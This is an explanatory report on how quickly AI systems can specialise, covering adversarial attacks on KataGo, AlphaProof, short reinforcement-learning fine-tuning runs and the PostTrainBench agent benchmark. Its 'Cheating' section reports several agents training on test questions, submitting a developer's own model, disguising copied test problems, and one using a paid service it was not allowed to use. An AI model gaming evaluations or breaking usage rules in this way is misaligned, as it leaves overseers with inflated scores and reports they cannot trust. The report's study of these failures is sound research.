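Hanson replied that he had never denied the existence of simple, general and powerful tools. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions with simple mathematics. He considered AlphaGo Zero another good tool of this kind, but argued that most real problems take complicated combinations of tools, and that most of the work is managing the complexity. He thought a program that played one game was little evidence of whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as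 broad as the economy, which was the question that mattered to him.

Hanson was right about the breadth of the evidence, but he gave that evidence too little weight. Earlier game programs contained a lot of hand-built knowledge of the kind he described, and a simpler design made it unnecessary. But the reason is specific to games. The rules of Go determine everything there is to know about playing it well, so a program with the rules and enough chips can generate that knowledge itself. No set of rules for chemistry lets a computer do the same with a comparable amount of computation.

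Language models have since provided some evidence for both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. A fairly uniform design learns law, programming and chemistry, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But it learns them largely from text written by people in those fields, so it depends heavily on the accumulated content that Hanson thought essential.

### Superhuman programs that amateurs can beat

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) reported a serious weakness in some of the strongest Go programs, including KataGo. They trained an "adversary" program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. An early version got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game. After the researchers blocked that trick, a new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded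 and captured the ring.

This adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo playing well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo ran ten million steps of search per move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary plays badly, and Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly, according to the project's page *Human games*.

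*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes a team's win over KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have used the trick against several other leading programs.

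Repairing the weakness turned out to be hard. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer had begun starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The retrained program held off the original adversary, but a retrained adversary beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched heavily.
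- The researchers trained a defender against nine successive generations of attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of its games when the defender searched moderately.
- They built a Go program around a different type of neural network. It fell for the ring trick as well.

The third result suggests that the flaw does not come from one network design, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only plays opponents with its own strengths and habits may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. Its millions of games would then be less varied than one might expect. KataGo practised on many examples of the trick and still lost to slight variations, while a human novice can learn to avoid it from a short explanation.

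Whether KataGo is an expert depends on whether expertise requires reliability as well as a high average. KataGo is far better than any professional at winning games against people who play normally. But no professional would lose that ring of stones, let alone with a nine-stone advantage. Records of fast learning nearly always measure average performance, and a system can reach a superhuman average long before it is reliable. This unreliability matters a great deal for an AI whose opponents study its weaknesses. It is less reassuring about an AI that could do harm, because an attacker with a blind spot may still succeed most of the time.

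### Practising mathematics with a proof checker

A computer can check mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. A mathematician or a program writes the proof in steps, and the checker rejects any step that does not follow. Proving a statement then becomes something like a game of solitaire, in which the statement is the starting position, the steps are moves, and an accepted proof is a win.

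*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof, a DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero, learned to find proofs in Lean by practising alone. A Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of the right strength, but a theorem prover needs a supply of problems, some of them easy enough for it to solve. DeepMind therefore used software to translate mathematical problems from ordinary language into Lean, which produced about 80 million statements, according to Nature Asia (2025).

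For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning while it works. It generates millions of variants of the problem, tries to prove them, and trains on its successes. To prove a statement about all whole numbers, for example, it might first practise on even numbers or on a version with an extra assumption. As it gets better at the variants, it comes closer to proving the original. This training changes the model's weights and specialises it very narrowly, in a single problem and its variants.

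AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, matching the score of a silver medallist (Google DeepMind, 2024). This took several days of computation, according to the passage quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), while the students have nine hours. Nature Asia reports that Hubert and colleagues also note limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended question.

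General language models have since gone much further. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems could no longer distinguish between the best models.

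In 14 months, AI went from failing almost all of these problems to solving almost all of them. That is very fast for a field in which people train for a decade before doing research. But no single system learned at that rate. Developers replaced one model with another, and the progress depended on their research, their training runs and far more computing power than AlphaZero used. The scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from practice on checkable problems, rather than from better pre-training or longer thinking on each question. They do show that rapid progress in checkable domains has extended beyond games with a few pages of rules.

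### Three days to a proof

In early November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about an input that a computer reads piece by piece. It means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs. The system ran a model that Anthropic had not released and found the proof on the third day of its run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Lean has certified the proof, and experts have worked through and understood it.

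The three days measure how fast the model applied mathematics it had already learned in training. It may also have learned during those days, for example which approaches fail, but that learning depended on its earlier training.

AlphaGo Zero played Go much better when it searched ahead before each move than when it used its trained network alone. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. After 40 days of training, the network alone was rated 3,055, a little below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same network was rated 5,185, a gain of more than 2,000 points without any further training.

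The boundary between training and problem-solving is less clear for AlphaProof, because it trains on variants of a problem while solving it. Still, a model that already has the skills a dangerous project requires may be able to complete the project in a few days.

### Why practice was so fast

Go, chess and formal proof have exact rules, fast trials and unambiguous feedback. A computer can use the rules to simulate the whole domain, so AlphaGo Zero could look ahead through thousands of continuations. A trial uses little electricity and takes seconds or minutes, and thousands can run at once. The result shows whether the program succeeded, so the program doesn't have to average out luck over many trials or wait for an expert's opinion.

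A learner also needs practice at a suitable level of difficulty. In self-play the opponent improves along with the player, and AlphaProof's variants of a hard problem provide easier steps towards solving it. KataGo's failures show that even an enormous amount of such practice can leave gaps in a system's skill.

An AI can practise parts of other professions almost as easily on its own. A programmer's code either passes its tests or fails them, usually within minutes, though tests can miss errors that a proof checker would catch. Practice is much slower when trials take place in a laboratory or a clinic. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had taken a day, and DeepMind had run 100 at a time, training would have taken about 134 years instead of three days.

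## How much can a short fine-tuning run add?

A language model starts fine-tuning with what it learned in pre-training, whereas AlphaZero started from random weights. In experiments since 2025, researchers have roughly doubled language models' scores on mathematics tests using about seven hours of chip time, or using a single practice problem. These results support the strong claim about fast specialisation only if the training taught the models new mathematics, rather than drawing out abilities they already had.

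### Two kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning works like pre-training, on a much smaller set of texts. The developer collects questions with worked answers, and the training procedure makes each token of the answer more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. The error it reduces is:

**error = − Σ log p(next token | question and answer so far)**

A token that the model gave a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the error, while one it gave 90% adds only 0.1. So training corrects the model most where the worked answer differs from what the model would have written.

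In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the reward may depend on a correct final answer, a passed software test, a valid proof or a simulator score, to take the examples in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Most of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The procedure then compares the attempts with each other:

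**advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores**

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method can only strengthen solutions the model already produces occasionally.

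### Twenty-six minutes, or one problem

In the best-known short run, *s1* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 carefully chosen questions. Each question came with reasoning and an answer from a stronger model, Google's Gemini Thinking Experimental. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem set from a contest for strong American high school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

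The researchers also controlled how long the model reasoned, either by cutting it off or by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. With this "budget forcing", the AIME score reached 56.7%, or 17 problems instead of the original eight, though most of that improvement came from the fine-tuning. The score rose from 84.0% to 93.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 49.0% to 59.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, later found that longer reasoning seemed to improve scores largely because the cut-offs lowered them, not because the extra reasoning raised them.

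The 26 minutes don't include the time spent choosing the questions, pre-training Qwen, or building Gemini, which supplied the reasoning. Still, one researcher could do a run of this size, as could an AI agent with access to the chips. Training on far more data helped only moderately. A model of the same size that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the same AIME.

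In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut the training data to a single problem. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics. Training it on one geometry problem raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training it on 1,209 problems gave almost the same scores, 73.6% and 35.9%. A question about wind pressure on a sail worked about as well as the geometry problem.

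The model had very little data but a lot of practice, making 1,024 attempts at its one problem in every training step. Its best MATH500 scores came after about 1,900 steps, or nearly two million attempts. Within the first 100 steps it had learned to solve the training problem almost every time, yet its scores on other problems kept improving. Late in training, its reasoning about the training problem became a mix of correct calculation and multilingual gibberish, while its answers to the test questions stayed readable and accurate.

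Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, tried the same approach across several disciplines. They used AI models to write a problem combining biology, chemistry and physics, which was to calculate how many photons of violet light it would take to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, on this problem for 140 steps of 2,048 attempts each. Its average score across eight subject groups rose from 6.4% to 30.8%. Physics rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, chemistry from 4.4% to 15.7%, and biology from 5.1% to 54.2%. Training on about 1,400 selected mathematics problems instead gave an average of 25.0%, and training on the larger collection they came from gave 19.5%.

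| Run | Starting model | Material | Amount of training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s1* | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 worked answers | 26 minutes on 16 H100s | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% (56.7% with budget forcing) |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 problem | about 2 million attempts | MATH500 | 36.0% | 73.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 problem | about 287,000 attempts | Eight subject groups | 6.4% | 30.8% |

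### What one problem cannot teach

A single question about photons and DNA can't contain the biology needed to answer half of a varied set of biology questions. The model must have learned nearly all of that biology in pre-training. The answer that Li and colleagues rewarded, two photons, even appears to be wrong. By the problem's own figures, two photons supply about 598.5 kilojoules per mole and the bonds need 600, so the answer should be three. Wang and colleagues also rewarded a slightly wrong answer to their sail problem, 12.8, when the exact answer is closer to 12.7.

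Wang and colleagues tested how much the reward mattered. When they removed it and kept only a term that encourages varied output, the MATH500 score still rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. When they rewarded the absurd answer 929725, which the model essentially never produced, the score reached 64.4%. Rewarding the usual answer with the same settings raised it to 74.8%, so roughly 70% of that improvement needed no information about which answers were right.

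This is partly because the untrained model often failed to give a usable answer. On one algebra question it repeated the word "Highlight" and never reached a conclusion. Wang and colleagues found that most of the gain from some training problems may come from fixing the format of the answers, though the sail problem clearly improved results beyond that. Qwen2.5-7B's initial 5.1% in biology seems to have the same cause, since several of the tests are multiple choice and guessing would score higher.

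Li and colleagues also put a single example problem in the untrained model's input. The best examples raised the average score from 6.4% to 19.4%, more than half of what training achieved. An elementary algebra problem raised the biology score to 40.3%. This kind of in-context learning takes seconds and isn't learning biology in the ordinary sense.

The starting model matters too. When Wang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the sail problem, its MATH500 score rose only from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training on the set of 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%. Alibaba's models probably gained more because they already had more mathematical ability that they weren't using. If the practice itself had taught mathematics, Llama should have improved more than it did.

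### Counting attempts with pass@k

A model with a latent skill should succeed now and then before any training. Researchers look for such successes with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then:

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

Imagine a test with two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. The averages over the two problems are:

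| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

After training, the model does much better than before when it gets one attempt, but much worse when it gets a hundred. It now reliably solves a problem it could already solve sometimes, but it can no longer solve the other problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew, usually in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained counterpart by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions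 more frequent without adding new ones, and had often narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

They found that distillation was different, because a student model can learn ways of reasoning from its teacher that are new to it. This complicates the usual reading of *s1*, which suggested that its fine-tuning activated an ability the model already had. Gemini's 1,000 worked answers might have activated that ability and also taught the model some new methods.

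Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on problems it rarely solved. For 24 of 25 such problems from a set of school-level questions, at least one successful attempt had sound reasoning. For the AIME, they found sound reasoning in five of six clear cases. The base models also caught up in programming, where guesswork almost never passes all the tests.

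A model can also have a high pass@256 without being good at the task. If a computer can check the answers, a user can run the base model 256 times and keep an attempt that works. Without a checker, the user has to trust the first answer, so raising the success rate from one in ten to nine in ten is most of the difference between a useless system and an expert one, even if the skill was already latent in the base model.

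### What changes inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked which internal features of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, became stronger over 600 steps of reinforcement learning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to something recognisable. The features that grew most responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

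Du and colleagues scored each answer in two ways. The strict score required a correct answer inside the tags that the training rewarded, and the lenient score accepted a correct answer in any format. The short run raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% but the lenient score only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In one example, the model had worked out the right answer before training but left off the tags. When the researchers took the untrained model and artificially strengthened the features that training had strengthened, its strict score reached 19.2%.

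A much longer run did more. Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 further steps, and the lenient score rose from 0.300 to 0.408. The earlier run had appeared to level off only because its schedule kept shrinking the updates. Their error margins on similar scores are about eight points either way, so the size of this gain is uncertain. The formatting changed mostly within 50 steps, but the mathematics took many times longer to improve, so the rapid rise in the score over those first 50 steps is almost no evidence of how fast the model could improve at mathematics.

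In another test, Du and colleagues took 29 school-level problems that a related base model got wrong before training and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. These problems are easy, though, and on harder ones the base model may be able to solve a smaller share of what the trained model can.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 harder problems from four years of the AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen3-4B, another small Alibaba model, from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. Replacing only about 4% of tokens in this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain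 by itself.

Training may add more than the small number of changed tokens suggests. An amateur chess player who could ask a grandmaster about one move in 25 would also play much better, but that wouldn't mean the amateur already knew those moves. When Zhang and colleagues used the untrained model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, after the same preceding text, the score reached only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for tokens borrowed from the trained model. Simply imitating the trained model's habits lowered the score. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, for instance, cut it to 4.5%. On problems where the untrained model had failed every attempt, about three-quarters of the useful replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and the gain depended on choosing the right word in the right place.

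The pass@k results from the same experiment don't rule out either interpretation. With 256 attempts, the untrained and trained models solved almost the same share of problems, 61.6% and 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, a statistically clear improvement over the trained model but not over the untrained one. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results don't show that reinforcement learning creates lines of reasoning the base model could never produce.

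### When longer training might create an ability

Eliciting an ability is harder to distinguish from teaching one when a task has many steps. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the solution 36% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but its ability to solve the whole problem is new for practical purposes.

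Some research suggests that fine-tuning can do more than elicit abilities the base model already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses theory and experiments to argue that reinforcement learning improves a model's performance on small tasks it can already do and combines them into longer chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, also cites findings that trained models can produce solutions absent from the base model.

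In a controlled experiment, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended the strategies models already knew but did not lead them to discover a missing one. The models were first taught to solve artificial arithmetic problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or both ways, and then trained with reinforcement learning. Those that had learned only one strategy extended it from problems of two to five steps to problems of six to nine, then stalled at about 60% accuracy for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning. Models that had learned both did better because they learned which one to use for which problem.

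Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a way past that limit with a little outside help. They worked with five open models of seven or eight billion weights. In each of three rounds they:

1. gave the model 256 attempts at every practice problem, to find out which ones it could barely solve or not solve at all
2. fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that boundary
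3. ran ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

Across three mathematics tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. The method used only about 60 worked solutions, so the models were not just copying a large collection of answers. Part of the gain could still come from more varied guessing, since two of the three tests were AIME papers, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Because the teacher was essential, the result is evidence for combining reinforcement learning with a teacher, not for unaided practice.

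The best evidence that unaided practice helps comes from longer runs. Liu and colleagues (2025) report that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Together with the slow improvement that Du and colleagues measured, this suggests that reinforcement learning can add real ability, but much more slowly than it repairs formatting. Most of the sceptical results come from small models and fairly short runs. Developers of the strongest systems can train much larger models for much longer, and limits that hold for a model with 1.5 billion weights may not hold for theirs.

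### A domain missing from the training data

A fast gain in mathematics is a good reason to expect fast gains in other subjects that a model has read about at length but handles badly. It is very weak evidence about a domain that was absent from pre-training. The runs described here were fast because the models could already produce good solutions some of the time, which they could not do in a new domain.

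Reinforcement learning would suffer first. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts at each problem, more than 99% of the groups contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. If attempts take little compute, making more of them could compensate, since two million would still include about 2,000 successes. At a success rate of one in a billion, two million attempts would almost certainly include none. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on a problem it almost never solved, its MATH500 score rose by only nine points, compared with more than 35 for the best problems.

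The developer would then need easier problems that lead up to the hard ones, or worked solutions from a person or model that already has the skill. The *s1* researchers could get 1,000 solutions from Gemini because it was already good at mathematics. In a field that no AI has mastered, human experts would have to write the solutions, and 1,000 careful ones might take months. That time would count toward the preparation term in the earlier formula, and faster chips would not shorten it.

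Teaching a model new facts is a separate problem from improving its reasoning. In *s1*, a thousand examples were enough to change how a model reasoned about mathematics it had already seen. But Yang needed hundreds of millions of tokens of synthetic text to teach a model the contents of a few hundred articles and books.

Few real domains are entirely new to a model. A programming language released last month shares most of its ideas with older ones, and a new laboratory technique uses familiar chemistry. A model might learn the familiar part in an afternoon and the unfamiliar part slowly, so its overall score would rise quickly and then flatten.

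Before training, a developer can get some idea of how much of the skill a model already has by putting a few example problems in its input and allowing it a few hundred attempts at each test question. If it starts to succeed, a short run will probably make it much better. If it still fails every time, the 26-minute training run in *s1* doesn't indicate how long it will need. An ordinary test score can't distinguish these cases, because a model that has the skill but presents it badly may score as low as one that was never trained on the subject. This is one reason to include fine-tuning in tests for dangerous abilities.

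## Can an AI system run its own specialised training?

In most fine-tuning experiments, people choose the examples, write the training code and decide when to stop. An AI that could do this work itself would not have to wait for a laboratory's engineers whenever it lacked a skill. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) tested how close current agents were to doing so. Each agent received a small base model, a target test, one Nvidia H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score. The agents had internet access but no starter code, training data or human help.

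The four base models were Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. Each name ends with the model's size in billions of weights. Pairing each model with each of the seven target tests gave 28 combinations. An agent could run the target test as often as it liked, but it could not train on the test's questions, alter the testing program or submit a different model. Afterwards another AI model read the agent's code to check for cheating, and a run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score.

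### How the scoring works

Each of the four base models also exists in a version that its developers post-trained themselves. Rank and colleagues use the distance between that version and the base model to decide how much each test counts:

**weight of a test = 1 ÷ (score of the developers' version − score of the base model)**

The final score is a weighted average of seven tests. The weights are set so that closing the whole gap between the base models and the developers' versions on any one test adds the same amount to the score, about 6.2 points. The developers' versions lead by 27.5 percentage points on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, and by 83.5 on function calling, so one point on the AIME counts about three times as much as one point on function calling. An agent that closed all seven gaps would raise the score from the base models' 7.5 to the developers' 51.1.

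The table shows scores averaged over the four models. The best agent in March was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples in the base model's input, with no training. The last column shows how much of the gap between the base model and the developers' version the agent closed.

| Test | Base model | Few-shot prompting | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' version | Gap closed by Opus 4.6 |
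|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
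| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |
| **Weighted average** | **7.5** | **18.1** | **23.2** | **51.1** | **36%** |

Training by Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average score, but few-shot prompting, which takes seconds, achieved two-thirds of that gain. The training's lead over prompting came entirely from the function-calling test. On the other six tests together, prompting contributed 18.0 points to the weighted score and training 17.5. The comparison slightly favours prompting, because the trained models had to answer in a fixed chat format that the prompted ones did not use.

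### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions from descriptions. The agent first listed seven tasks, checked the clock and the chip, and tested Gemma on 20 problems before training it. Gemma solved none of them.

The agent then searched the web for a public collection of programming exercises and wrote a training program that used low-rank adaptation, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. To avoid accidentally training on the test, it filtered out exercises containing any of more than 70 function names from HumanEval.

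The agent next started two passes through all 203,178 exercises, apparently without working out how long they would take. The run timed out after five hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete and had nine hours still to go. With a little under four hours left, the agent cut the exercises to 20,000 and trained on them once, but could not test the result because a configuration file was missing. It worked out that Gemma needs this file because the model also handles images, downloaded it, and measured a score of 28.7% on 150 problems. A final run on 30,000 exercises reached 37.3%.

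The attempt took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Opus fees, plus up to $30 for the chip. Competent engineers could do the same work, but most would charge more.

The failed run used about 60% of the time, so better planning would have helped this agent more than a faster chip. With one chip and runs that last for hours, an agent gets only a few rounds to learn from its mistakes. More time did not always help. Agents averaged 10% to 12% after one hour. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before using ten.

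### Beating the developers at one thing

In three cases, an agent trained a model that scored higher on a test than the developer's own version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. An agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. An agent also trained Gemma-3-4B to 33% on the science questions in GPQA, compared with 31% for Google's version.

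These results are striking for ten hours on one chip, since developers may use thousands of chip-hours for post-training. But the agent only had to improve one score and could sacrifice everything else, while the developers wanted a model that could hold a conversation, reason, write code, use several languages and refuse dangerous requests. Rank and colleagues therefore present the results as evidence that agents can do focused training, not that they could produce a good general assistant.

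This narrowness matters less when the goal is specialisation, because an AI that needs a tool for one job doesn't need it to do anything else. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, a page that tracks the results, describes the average over all 28 combinations as a measure of broad competence at post-training. That is a fair description of the agents, even though each model they produce is a specialist.

The more serious limitation is that the target covers only a small part of a profession. In the function-calling test, the model reads a request and the description of a function, and must write a correctly formed call with exactly the right values. Software agents do this constantly, but it is a small part of a programmer's work. The test also gives an immediate and exact score. The agents did worst on creative writing, where quality is hardest to define, and on competition mathematics, where the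 small models started with the least ability.

### How much of the gain was formatting

Rank and colleagues expect going from 7.5 to around 30 to be relatively easy, because an agent can do it by teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its answers correctly. A base model may respond to a multiple-choice question with another question, or give the right answer in a form the testing program does not recognise.

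On GPQA, the small base models averaged 8.5%, although guessing among the four options would give 25%. Opus 4.6, the best agent, raised the average to 25.5%. This accounts for 3.8 of the 15.7 points by which it improved the overall score, so about a quarter of its total gain came from bringing the models up to chance level.

Few-shot prompting gives similar evidence for some of the other tests. Qwen3-4B solved 67.7% of HumanEval and 74.4% of GSM8K when it saw a few examples first, so it had clearly learned a good deal of programming and arithmetic before any agent fine-tuned it. When fine-tuning raises such a model's scores, it does so mostly by eliciting skills the model already had.

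Some gains fit this explanation less well. Few-shot prompting left Gemma-3-4B at 0.5% on HumanEval, whereas training run by Opus 4.5 brought it to 37.3%. Prompting also barely helped on function calling, where training helped most. Training may have fixed a formatting problem that the examples in the prompt did not, or it may have taught the model something new. The test reports only final scores, which are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

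### Cheating

Rank and colleagues also found that agents broke the rules in various ways. Their audit of the agents tested later flagged 23 cases of training on test material, across five agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 of these cases in 84 runs, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

Some agents did not hide what they were doing. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, and a comment in its code stated that this was to overfit to the test. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train Qwen3-1.7B and finally submitted Alibaba's own post-trained version, which it stated in the program's description. Opus 4.6 was less open in one case, when it copied test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names but left the problems otherwise unchanged.

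About two and a half hours into another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. After several more hours of failed training, it used the service for that anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of its context window by then. If so, the violation was closer to forgetting than to deceit, but a supervisor who relied on the rule would have been no better protected.

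GPT-5.1 Codex Max also broke the rules repeatedly on function calling, where it had its best result. The public dataset for that test has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and the agent often trained on it. It averaged 30.8% on function calling, far below the 89% it reached with Gemma, probably in part because runs caught cheating received the base model's score. Any cheating the checker missed would raise the average instead, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their checker could both miss cheating and flag runs that followed the rules.

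The line between studying and cheating is not always clear. Opus 4.6 looked up the numbers of the function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote new exercises aimed at those failures. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination. A good teacher also chooses exercises based on a student's mistakes, but if those mistakes come from the final exam, the student will get good at that exam and not necessarily at the subject. The rules allowed every agent to run the target test repeatedly and keep its best model, which gives even an honest agent a slight advantage on those questions.

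If an AI directing its own specialisation measures its progress with a test that it can study or alter, its score may rise in hours without any corresponding gain in skill. Someone would have to test the system on new problems to find out whether it had improved, and an AI working alone would have to do this itself.

### Newer agents and newer rules

Scores rose quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9. Opus 4.5 scored 17.1 two months later, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2 within roughly six months of the first result. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, list official results for a revised version of the benchmark, v1.1:

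- Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.84.
- Kimi K3 scored 31.96.
- Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28.56.
- GPT-5.5 scored 27.23.

Opus 4.8 had thus closed about 60% of the gap to the developers' versions.

These scores are not directly comparable because the benchmark's rules have changed. Its team released v1.1 in July 2026 to make cheating harder, and by September v1.2 had separate rules for judging how agents use outside AI services. A run that passed under one version might therefore fail under another. The scoring of failures has also changed. In March an agent could finish below the untrained models, and several did, but the official procedure that Gao and colleagues describe raises any score below the base model's to match it. That change adds little to a strong agent's average. Stricter rules against cheating should lower scores, so the rise since March probably reflects better agents, but comparing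 scores across versions can't establish how much they improved.

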